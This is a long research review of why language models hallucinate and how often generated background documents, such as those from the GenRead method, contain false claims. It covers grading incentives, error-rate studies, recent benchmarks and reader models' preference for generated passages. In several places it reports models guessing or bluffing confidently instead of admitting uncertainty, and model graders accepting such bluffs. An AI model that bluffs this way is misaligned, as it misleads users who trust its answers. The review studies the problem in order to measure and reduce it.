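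The *Nature* version tests whether accuracy scores discourage a simple fix for wrong answers. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the fix, even though it makes the model more reliable. When the questions stated that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, the same fix raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, on an equivalent scale where a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses one.

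GenRead's own metrics, exact match and Recall@K, also give no credit for "I don't know". Yu and colleagues chose their zero-shot prompt by recall, so they would have been unlikely to choose one that produced cautious documents.

### Objections and replies

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that grading is the underlying problem. They argue that a transformer, the standard design for language models, continues patterns in text and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact. In their view, rewards could teach it to say "I don't know", but not when to say it. Their evidence is an external checker from their own earlier work, which compares answers with a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. The checker's success shows that external checking can work, but it doesn't rule out a solution through training.

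An experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) counts against the stronger part of their claim. After training that favoured expressing uncertainty over answering incorrectly, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA. It mostly declined those it would otherwise have got wrong, and accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model must therefore contain some usable signal about which questions it can answer correctly. But about 60% of its remaining answers were wrong, so the signal is weak or the training used it poorly.

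Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a table of stored answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is consistent with their bound because it would be badly calibrated, which makes $\delta$ large. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that further training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

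Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training data. In their framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Adding training data doesn't remove the problem if the model still innovates.

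The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real models can do better when a pattern helps, as in arithmetic. The result doesn't apply to the table of stored answers because the table returns only what it holds. A GenRead document could also be an exception if it only reworded known facts, but the prompt doesn't limit it to those.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the incentive to guess is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a random guess has a fair chance of being right, than for open-ended ones. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns only 1/365 of a point on average. Background documents are open-ended, so this part of the theory probably applies less strongly to them.

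A 2026 LessWrong post on the paper's abstract and introduction, *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, asks why leading models hallucinate much less than they used to if developers train for benchmark scores that reward guessing. It also suggests that graders may mistake plausible falsehoods for correct answers. Kalai and colleagues agree that language models used as graders sometimes mark bluffs as correct, and in the *Nature* version they say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. The fall shows that developers can reduce hallucination without changing the benchmarks. The theory identifies a pressure towards guessing but doesn't measure how strongly it affects any particular model.

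### What the GenRead prompt adds

These explanations apply to any factual request. GenRead's request for a background document adds pressures of its own.

The GenRead prompt presupposes that an answer exists and that the model can supply it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of causes, illustrates fabrication with the question of who first travelled to Mars, to which a model replies "Sarah Collins in 2022". A truthful background document would have to reject the question, which the prompt does not instruct the model to do.

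The prompt also mentions Wikipedia. Encyclopedia articles seldom mention what their writers don't know, so a model that imitates them well will tend to state its claims as fact, without expressing doubt. The second prompt then limits the answer to "just one entity", which would remove any hedge in the document.

A model can become more likely to decline a question, rather than invent an answer, when the prompt explicitly gives it that option. In the LessWrong post, the default DeepSeek chatbot invented a birthday for Kalai three times in a row, but correctly said it didn't know when the prompt allowed that answer. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions they should have declined. Neither test used background documents, but both suggest that some of GenRead's false documents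 result from how the request is worded rather than from the model being completely unable to recognise what it doesn't know.

A document also contains more claims than a short answer does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training which rewards length and confidence over accuracy pushes models towards detailed fabrications. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an open-ended response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, and by that standard length matters a great deal. If each sentence were independently true with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten sentences of a document were true would be

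$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

In practice, errors in different sentences of a document are not independent. A model that has learned a subject well may get every sentence right, while one that mixes up two people may get most of them wrong, and an early mistake can lead to others. Errors are also more likely in specific details, such as the date of a composer's wedding, than in a general description of him.

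If every sentence still has a 0.95 chance of being true but the errors can cluster in any way, the chance of a fully true document can be anywhere from 50%, if no document contains more than one error, to 95%, if the errors all fall in the same few documents. Clustering therefore produces more documents without errors, but more errors in each document that has any.

### Invented and outdated documents

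A false document may contain invented claims, or claims that were true when the training text appeared but are now outdated. A model's parametric knowledge stays fixed after training, as Alansari and Luqman explain, so its documents can become false as the world changes. For example, a document might name a mayor who has since left office.

The theory of Kalai and colleagues explains invented facts better than outdated ones. It assumes that the training text is free of errors and treats each statement as permanently valid or invalid. An outdated fact may have appeared thousands of times in the training text, so a model can repeat it even when the singleton rate is low. More training text from the same period could reduce invention by filling gaps, but it would not correct outdated facts.

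The two kinds of error can also look different when a model writes several documents. Invented details often vary, like the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, which is a warning sign. But the documents may all agree when they repeat an outdated fact that the model learned well, or a common misconception in the training text, such as the belief that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb.

Adding a date would fix many outdated documents, because "As of 2021, the mayor was..." stays true after the mayor leaves office. It wouldn't fix a document that names an invented mayor. GenRead's prompt doesn't include an instruction to date the document. If someone publishes an undated document years after the model's training ended, the publication date makes the old information look current.

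### Why the theory gives no error rate

Calculating even a minimum error rate from the singleton theorem would require counting how often each relevant fact appears in the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely release. The facts counted would also have to match the questions people ask. The singleton rate might be low for television series and high for local officials, so one figure would not describe both.

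The lower bound is also hard to apply to GenRead because its model may be poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. GenRead used InstructGPT, which was also trained further after pretraining, so the theory gives no reason to assume that the miscalibration term $\delta$ is small. If $\delta$ is larger than the singleton rate, the lower bound is negative and doesn't rule out any error rate.

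## How often generated documents are wrong: studies that checked them

Two research groups manually checked documents that InstructGPT had written for Natural Questions. One group counted hallucinations in 8% of cases. The other found that 51% of the passages that offered an answer gave a wrong one. The figures are compatible because the groups counted different things.

### A hundred GenRead answers

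Yu and colleagues compared 100 of GenRead's answers with the answer key and sorted the mismatches by cause.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Answer matched the key | 49 |
| Question whose answer changes over time | 13 |
| Key missing an acceptable answer | 16 |
| No document had the answer: hallucination | 8 |
| No document had the answer: other | 4 |
| A document had the answer, but the reader missed it | 10 |

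The paper's text gives 12 reading errors instead of 10. It also reports 22 wrong predictions after excluding the faulty questions, and in 12 of those no document contained the answer. That leaves 10 reading errors, the only count that brings the total to 100.

Yu and colleagues attributed 29 mismatches to the question or the answer key, so GenRead may have given an acceptable answer to as many as 78 of the 100 questions. Some of these judgments are generous. For example, they accepted "Oklahoma" for where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, when the key has "Tulsa, Oklahoma". That answer wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know the town.

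The reading errors show that a true document can also lead to a false answer. For a question about when the fourth *Divergent* film was coming out, InstructGPT wrote that the film was originally due in June 2017 but was then delayed indefinitely. The reader answered "June 2017", although the studio never made the film.

The distinction between a hallucination and an "other" miss is unclear. One of the four "other" misses, a document on when people first made coffee into a drink, seems to be a hallucination too. It traces the history of coffee to the 10th century and then dates the earliest evidence of coffee or coffee drinking to the sixth, while the answer key says the 15th.

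Yu and colleagues do call another case a hallucination. Asked who wrote the first declaration of human rights, InstructGPT wrote that it was the Virginia Declaration of Rights, by George Mason, in 1776. Mason did draft that declaration, but the answer key lists the Cyrus Cylinder, an ancient clay object from Babylon. The question asked for a person, and the cylinder is called the first declaration largely because of the last shah of Iran, so InstructGPT's answer looks like a fair attempt at a badly framed question.

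With so few cases, judgements like these can noticeably change the measured rate. Even if every label is right and the 100 questions are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The 8 hallucinations were 8% of all the answers but more than a third of GenRead's 22 genuine errors.

### One passage at a time

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, checked the generated documents rather than the final answers. While developing a way to combine generated passages with retrieved ones, they hand-labelled 100 random examples from the passages that GenRead's developers had released. They first checked whether each passage contained a plausible answer to the question. If it did, they compared that answer with the key or searched Wikipedia to see whether it was right.

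They found a plausible answer in 94 of the 100. It was right in 46 and wrong in 48, which gives the figure of 51% (48 of 94). For a question about who played Floyd on *The Andy Griffith Show*, InstructGPT wrote that Floyd Lawson was a recurring character played by Walter Brennan. The actor was Howard McNear. Nothing in the passage reveals the mistake, since Brennan was a real actor of the period.

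Only six passages did not answer the question. The one printed in the paper describes the move of India's capital from Calcutta to Delhi in 1911 and the reasons for it, but doesn't mention who ordered it or indicate that anything is missing. So InstructGPT almost always gave an answer, which was about as likely to be wrong as right.

At least one of the 46 passages with right answers also contains a false statement. It gives 13 February 2015 as the release date of the New Nintendo 3DS XL, which matches the answer key, but adds that this was the date in both Japan and North America. Nintendo had released the console in Japan in October 2014. Zhang and colleagues were checking answers, so they counted this passage as free of hallucination.

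### Why the two counts differ

Both samples contain 100 questions from the same collection, so the clearest comparison is between 8 questions and 48 passages. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error puts the 48 between about 38 and 58.

| | Yu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they judged | The system's final answer | The answer given in a passage |
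| Documents per question | Several | One |
| Faulty answer keys | Put in a category of their own | Corrected by searching Wikipedia |
| What counted as a hallucination | A false document, when no document had the right answer and the final answer was wrong | Any wrong answer in the passage |

The number of documents probably matters most, because one right document out of ten can be enough. Consistent with this, Recall@K on Natural Questions rose from 40.1% with one sampled document to 66.2% with ten. The single-document score is close to the 46% from the hand check, which could also count right answers that were missing from the key.

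Extra documents help much less than they would if each were a fresh attempt. A single document misses 59.9% of the time, so ten independent ones would all miss with probability

$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1% of the time. In fact all ten missed on 33.8% of questions. Some of those misses are the fault of the answer key. The rest are questions on which InstructGPT failed ten times out of ten, and no amount of rereading its documents would have produced the answer.

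Extra documents can also add new false answers. In the *Good Will Hunting* case, the printed document names Robert Sean Leonard as the judge, but GenRead's final answer was Alan Arkin, which is also wrong. That name must have come from another document or from the reader model's memory.

The two groups also differed in which errors they counted. Yu and colleagues didn't look for falsehoods in the documents behind the 49 correct answers or the 29 disputed ones. If nine documents named the wrong actor and the reader picked the right one from the tenth, the case counted as a success.

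For someone who sees only the final answer of the ten-document system, a fair estimate is that 22% of answers were wrong, and that 8% of all answers were wrong because of hallucination. The 48% figure is a much better estimate of the risk to someone who reads a single document, or to a search engine that indexes one, though it may be slightly too high for zero-shot GenRead, which doesn't sample its document at random. None of these figures is an estimate of how many documents contain at least one false statement, which must be more than 48%.

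### Checking sentences automatically

These samples are small because checking by hand is slow. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) automated the checks in *Beyond Factuality* with CONNER, a framework of six measures. Four describe the text itself: factuality, relevance to the question, coherence, and informativeness (how unexpected the text is to an older language model). The other two, helpfulness and validity, describe what happens when a reader uses the text.

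CONNER scores factuality one sentence at a time:

1. It splits the document into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_m$.
2. For each sentence $s_i$, a retriever fetches the most relevant pieces of evidence $e_{i,1}, \dots, e_{i,l_i}$, mainly from Wikipedia.
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, compares the sentence with each piece of evidence.
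4. The sentence keeps its best score, so one supporting passage is enough.
5. CONNER combines the sentence scores into a score for the document.

If the document is as good as its weakest sentence, the formula is

$$S_{\text{fact}} = \min_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \mathrm{NLI}(s_i, e_{i,j})$$

Chen and colleagues also allow the average or the maximum in place of the minimum, and the choice makes a big difference. The passage about Floyd has two sentences, a true one saying that he was a recurring character and a false one naming the actor. The passage fails under the minimum, scores about half under the average and passes under the maximum.

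Three annotators rated 400 samples to check the automatic scores. On Natural Questions, the rank correlation between the factuality score and their ratings was 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the source of the text (1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none). That is high enough to compare sources of text, but too low to trust the score for any one document.

The table shows the results for 500 questions from Natural Questions. The models wrote their documents without examples in the prompt, and Meta's LLaMA was the reader that answered from each model's documents. Validity is the share of answers that the NLI model classifies as consistent with the right one. It is less strict than exact match and can count "PRC" as correct when the expected answer is "China".

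| Source of text | Supported | Unverified | Contradicted | Relevance (0 to 1) | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (Wikipedia passages) | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 36.9% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 58.4% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 32.5% |

DPR's near-perfect score is almost automatic, because its passages come from Wikipedia, as does most of the checker's evidence. The 2.2% that the checker failed to verify is better read as a rough measure of how often the checker itself misses. "ChatGPT" here refers to text-davinci-003 rather than the chatbot; text-davinci-003 succeeded the InstructGPT model that GenRead used.

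The percentages are also probably not shares of whole documents. With 500 questions, such a share would be a multiple of 0.2%, but ChatGPT's unrounded figure is 83.63%. If that figure is an average over sentences, fewer than 84% of the documents have support for every sentence.

Even so, this looks far better than the hand check, where half the answers were wrong. ChatGPT was a newer model, and the prompts that Chen and colleagues list include the question's topic, which GenRead's prompt doesn't. But most of the gap probably comes from scoring sentences instead of answers. A typical document contains one doubtful name among several details that are easy to verify. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to make errors in details smaller than a sentence, such as numbers, dates, and invented people and places, and that their scoring isn't designed to isolate these. The last column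 of the table is a better comparison. Readers gave valid answers from ChatGPT's documents 43.4% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues found right answers in 46% of InstructGPT's.

### Whether factual errors matter less than relevance

ChatGPT's text had less support than DPR's but led to more valid answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower factuality "does not significantly hinder downstream tasks" and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

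A passage can be true and still not help answer the question. For a question about what we call rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids, DPR retrieved an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the reader model answered "icy rain". The passage could not have led it to the correct answer, "acid rain". LLaMA's document about the song "The Glory of Love" wrongly calls the clarinettist Benny Goodman a singer, but it correctly says that Billy Hill wrote the song, and the reader model answered correctly. The second document is more useful to someone who only wants the answer. A system's designer who had to choose could reasonably prefer a source that is sometimes wrong but always on the subject to an accurate one that is often off it.

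The results for FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, are the obvious problem for this argument. Its text was nearly as relevant as LLaMA's (0.68 versus 0.73), but much less of it was supported (58.4% versus 94.2%), and valid answers fell by 9.5 points, to below DPR's level. For the same song, FLAN-T5 named Irving Berlin as the composer, and the reader model repeated this.

The helpfulness measure makes the failure clearer. It compares how hard the reader finds it to produce the right answer $a$ to question $q$ with the document $k$ and with $u$ random, unrelated documents $k_1^-, \dots, k_u^-$:

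$$S_{\text{help}} = 1 - \frac{L(a \mid q, k)}{\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u} L(a \mid q, k_i^-)}$$

$L$ is the reader's loss, which is high when the reader gives the right answer a low probability. The score is 1 for a perfect document and 0 for one no better than random text. Chen and colleagues normally round negative scores up to 0, but they also report the raw scores for three sizes of FLAN-T5, which range from −0.146 to −0.162. On average, the reader's loss was higher with FLAN-T5's documents than with unrelated text.

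The same paper reports figures for each source of text separately, so the claim can be checked within each one. The table below shows how well each measure predicted valid answers to Natural Questions, again on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Source of text | Factuality and validity | Relevance and validity |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| LLaMA | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT | 0.22 | 0.13 |

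Relevance is the better predictor for retrieved passages, while factuality is better for all three generators, though only slightly for LLaMA. All of these correlations are weak, but the pattern makes sense because a measure can only predict something if it varies. Almost everything DPR retrieves is true, so relevance is what distinguishes good passages from bad ones. Factuality can distinguish more among generated documents because almost all of them are relevant.

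Results from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker tells the other about a topic, also weaken the case for relevance. DPR's passages scored 0.09 for relevance and ChatGPT's scored 0.53, but replies based on DPR's passages were valid slightly more often (61.5% versus 59.8%). An irrelevant passage does less damage in this task because a reply counts as valid if the evidence supports it, even if it isn't a sensible thing to say next.

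The claim holds as a comparison between a search tool that often fails to find relevant text and a generator that usually stays on the subject. It doesn't justify ignoring errors in generated documents, and Chen and colleagues themselves write that such errors hinder the tasks. The lead of five to six and a half points in valid answers is also small for a sample of 500 questions.

Whether an error makes the answer wrong depends on where it falls. The error about Benny Goodman leaves the answer correct, while the one about Irving Berlin makes it wrong, but both count the same in a factuality score. Anyone who reads the document gets both kinds of error, and the one about Goodman would matter to someone looking up who recorded "The Glory of Love."

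### Rare topics, long documents and bigger models

Chen and colleagues studied what makes a generated document more likely to be false. They tested LLaMA on Wizard of Wikipedia and measured each topic's popularity by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2021. LLaMA was less reliable on topics that few people look up, where users are also least likely to notice a mistake and may have little else to read.

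LLaMA also made more errors in longer texts. This may be partly because each document was judged by its weakest sentence, so longer documents had more chances to fail. Putting example documents in the prompt tended to make the output longer, and LLaMA's supported share on Natural Questions fell from 94.2% to 89.0%. Chen and colleagues say that examples generally harm factuality, but ChatGPT's share rose on the same questions, from 83.6% to 86.1%. They recommend asking for concise documents, which still seems sensible.

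Larger versions of LLaMA and FLAN-T5 did not consistently score better on the measures of the text itself, although their documents led to better answers. This may be because the larger models were more often right about the fact that the question asked for, and getting that fact right barely changes sentence scores.

### Models of 2025 and 2026 answering from memory

All of these documents came from models that are now several generations old. Recent measurements mostly use short questions, which models answer without searching. These measurements improve on the older studies by separating wrong answers from refusals.

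*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, covers six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer, and it's easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Each model failed to get 61% of the questions right, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

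The benchmark also has a net score from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong ones lower it, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. Only three models scored above zero at launch, so nearly all the leading models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

Scores are much better now. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on the original questions. The table gives the shares for all four models.

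| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the last row probably understates the progress. But Fable 5.2 seems to have improved by answering more questions correctly, not by declining to answer more often. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time (12 out of 21).

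Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised benchmark, at 4%. This means at most 4% of all their answers are wrong, whatever their accuracy. A model can answer few questions correctly and still get a low rate if it declines nearly all the others. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on how its developers trained it, not only on its knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave responses that fitted the subject of the question 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Declining also leaves questions unanswered, about half of them in the case of both GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

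A newer model can also be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### From short answers to whole documents

A short-answer test comes closest to measuring how often a document would get its critical fact wrong. If a model answers "Walter Brennan" to a direct question, it will probably name him in a background document too. The two error rates don't match exactly, because writing a document first helped InstructGPT recall some answers it missed when asked directly. Benchmark questions are harder than most of what people ask, so error rates on everyday questions should be lower than those in the table.

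Refusals carry over least well from short answers to long responses. *HalluHard* (2026) used questions about specific artworks and research papers, some obscure and some invented, and found that models declined substantially more often in short-answer tasks than in long, open-ended ones. Letting a model reason first had no consistent effect. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 declined more often, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models declined less often.

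The wording of the request also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. On average, they hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. GenRead's prompt is more like the second question. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

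As a rough estimate, if Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a background document for every question in the revised benchmark and declined as often as it does with short answers, about 12% of the documents would give a wrong answer. If it never declined, and got every question it would have declined wrong, the figure would be 21%. Never declining could raise the error rate far more for Gemini 4, which avoids errors mainly by declining. Repeating the hand check of Zhang and colleagues on documents from these models would be more reliable than any such estimate. The check should also cover the rest of each document, because a short-answer test doesn't detect a passage that names the right composer but misstates whom he married.

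## How a reader model treats a false document: controlled experiments

GenRead's developers got their highest scores by giving the reader both generated and retrieved passages. A generated passage can easily be wrong, so the reader will sometimes get a false passage alongside a true one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested which of the two it follows. They used four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2), and all four usually followed the generated passage, even when it was false.

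### One passage of each kind

The experiment needed pairs of passages that disagreed, with only one leading to the right answer. Tan and colleagues built the pairs from Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

1. A retriever supplied its top passage from Wikipedia, and the model wrote a background document using GenRead's prompt. Such documents often ran to more than 250 words, compared with about 100 for a retrieved passage, so the researchers added a length limit to the prompt. This brought the average lengths to within 3% of each other.
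2. The model answered the question from each passage alone. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, which makes it likely that the answer came from the passage.
3. They then discarded every question except those for which exactly one of the two answers was right.
4. The model answered again with both passages in the prompt, in random order.

The table shows exact match scores when the same model wrote and read the generated passage. A reader that always followed the correct passage would score 100 in every column.

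| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

The 17.7 figure covers only questions that GPT-4 answered correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. With its own false passage added, it got more than four in five of them wrong.

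To measure the preference itself, the researchers traced each answer to its source. Let $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ be the share of answers that match the one the model gave from the generated passage alone, and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ the share that match the one it gave from the retrieved passage alone. Then

$$\mathrm{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

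DiffGR runs from −1, when every traceable answer comes from the retrieved passage, to 1, when every one comes from the generated passage. On the Natural Questions cases where the retrieved passage was right, 73.8% of GPT-4's answers matched the generated passage and 17.4% the retrieved one, which gives

$$\frac{0.738 - 0.174}{0.738 + 0.174} \approx 0.62$$

A perfect reader would score −1 on these cases and 1 on those where the generated passage was right. GPT-4 scored 0.62 and about 0.88, respectively. The gap suggests that it had some ability to tell a true passage from a false one, but its overall bias towards generated text was much stronger.

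The preference held across several changes to the setup. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, DiffGR was 0.70 when the generated passage came first and 0.67 when it came second. With Llama 2 7B, it was about 0.5 for two retrievers and 0.47 when people picked the Wikipedia passage. Models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than their own. GPT-3.5's DiffGR was 0.66 with its own passages and 0.58 with those of Llama 2 13B.

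### Why the generated passage wins

The reader model may favor a generated passage because it repeats what the model already holds in its weights. To test this, Tan and colleagues asked each question without any passage and kept only the cases in which the model's own answer, the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer all differed. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, this left 457 of 857 cases. Given both passages, the model chose the generated passage's answer in 67.8% of them, the retrieved passage's answer in 12.9% and its original answer in 0.9%. DiffGR, which measures the preference for generated over retrieved passages, changed little, from 0.66 to 0.68.

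Agreement with the model's first answer therefore can't be the main cause. It may contribute slightly for GPT-4, since DiffGR fell from 0.62 to 0.56 on the filtered cases. The test can also miss some of this effect, because a direct question reveals only a model's most probable answer, and the false answer in its document may have been a close second.

Similarity to the question seems to matter more. One TriviaQA question asks which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was being built. GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi", but the correct answer is Rawalpindi. The document GPT-3.5 generated begins "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi", which repeats the question almost word for word. The retrieved passage mentions that the capital "was first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s", which a reader has to connect with the dates in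 the question.

The researchers measured each passage's similarity to the question partly by word overlap, which is the number of words a sentence in the passage shares with the question divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the TriviaQA cases where the generated passage was wrong, overlap averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The researchers ranked these cases by this gap and split them into five equal groups. The preference for generated text was generally stronger in groups with a larger gap.

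That result is a correlation, and passages that closely resemble the question may also differ from others in other ways. The researchers also tried to vary similarity directly, but found it hard to get models to write a passage that answered the question without resembling it.

Embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether a passage is true, even when the passage is compared with a text containing the correct answer. In a side experiment in *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote true passages to make the key facts wrong while keeping the style and structure the same. Three standard embedding models then ranked each true passage and two altered versions by similarity to a text containing the question and the correct answer. The models scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on the average of 1 divided by the true passage's rank, where random ranking would give about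 0.61 and perfect ranking 1.

The last cause Tan and colleagues tested was completeness. Retrieval systems often cut articles into blocks of 100 words, so a passage can start or stop in the middle of a thought. One TriviaQA question asks what the Allies called the German "Siegfried Line" in the First World War. The retrieved passage gives the right name, the Hindenburg Line, but ends partway through a sentence about a different line. GPT-3.5's document is a complete short article, but it gives a false answer, the "Westwall", and dates the line's construction to between 1936 and 1940, too late for a First World War defence.

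To separate the effect of completeness from that of length, the researchers had models write longer documents, then cut them to the length of a retrieved passage. They compared these with naturally short documents that were about equally similar to the question. On Natural Questions, cutting at the end of a sentence lowered DiffGR from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 13B. Cutting mid-sentence lowered it only slightly further. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's DiffGR fell only from 0.64 to 0.58.

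The reader model still favored incomplete generated passages more often than retrieved ones, so completeness explains only part of the preference. Designers can change completeness more easily than the other causes because they decide how to divide the articles into passages.

### What the preference costs

The 17.7% score is very low, but judging GPT-4's preference also requires the other column. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 had 1,120 cases where only the generated passage led to the right answer and 763 where only the retrieved passage did. Multiplying these counts by its scores gives the number of these questions it answered correctly, which the table compares with three simple policies.

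| Policy | Generated passage right (1,120) | Retrieved passage right (763) | Total right (of 1,883) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading both | 1,023 | 135 | 1,158 |
| Always follow the generated passage | 1,120 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Always follow the retrieved passage | 0 | 763 | 763 |
| Always follow the right passage | 1,120 | 763 | 1,883 |

GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 628 questions that it could answer from the retrieved passage alone, about 5% of the 12,367 questions the researchers started with. In about 563 of the 628 cases, it gave the false answer from the document it had generated.

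Yet always trusting retrieval would have produced 395 fewer right answers. When GPT-4's documents and the retrieved passages disagreed, the documents were right more often, so a reader with no other information would do better to follow them. GPT-4 mostly failed to identify the cases where the retrieved passage was right. Reading both passages gave it only 38 more correct answers than following its own document every time.

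This balance depends on how good the generator is. Let $G$ be the number of conflicts in which only the generated passage is right and $R$ the number in which only the retrieved one is. If GPT-4's scores stayed the same, reading both would beat always trusting retrieval when

$$0.913\,G + 0.177\,R > R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad G > 0.90\,R$$

When GPT-4 read its own documents, the number of cases with the generated passage right ($G$) was about 1.47 times the number with the retrieved passage right ($R$). When Llama 2 7B wrote the documents for GPT-4 to read, $G$ was only 600 and $R$ was 1,627. If GPT-4 favored generated passages at the same rates as it did with its own, it would answer about 836 of those questions correctly, roughly half of what it would get by always trusting retrieval. Its preference for Llama's passages was somewhat weaker, so the actual number is probably higher, but still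 far below 1,627.

A strong generator can be in the same position as Llama 2 7B when the topic is rare. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually produce it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions.

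Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Multiplying these figures gives a recall rate of about 84% for all the popular facts and 60% for all the rare ones. A generator that fails more often on rare topics will have a smaller $G$ on those topics, so the same preference for its documents will cause more errors.

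Recent events are a harder case because a model can't recall what happened after its training ended. If the question has a new answer, $G$ is close to zero and the reader should favour the retrieved passage in nearly every conflict. This assumes that the search collection covers the topic. When neither passage has the right answer, the reader's preference doesn't affect the score, although it may determine which false answer the user gets.

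### Ten passages of each kind

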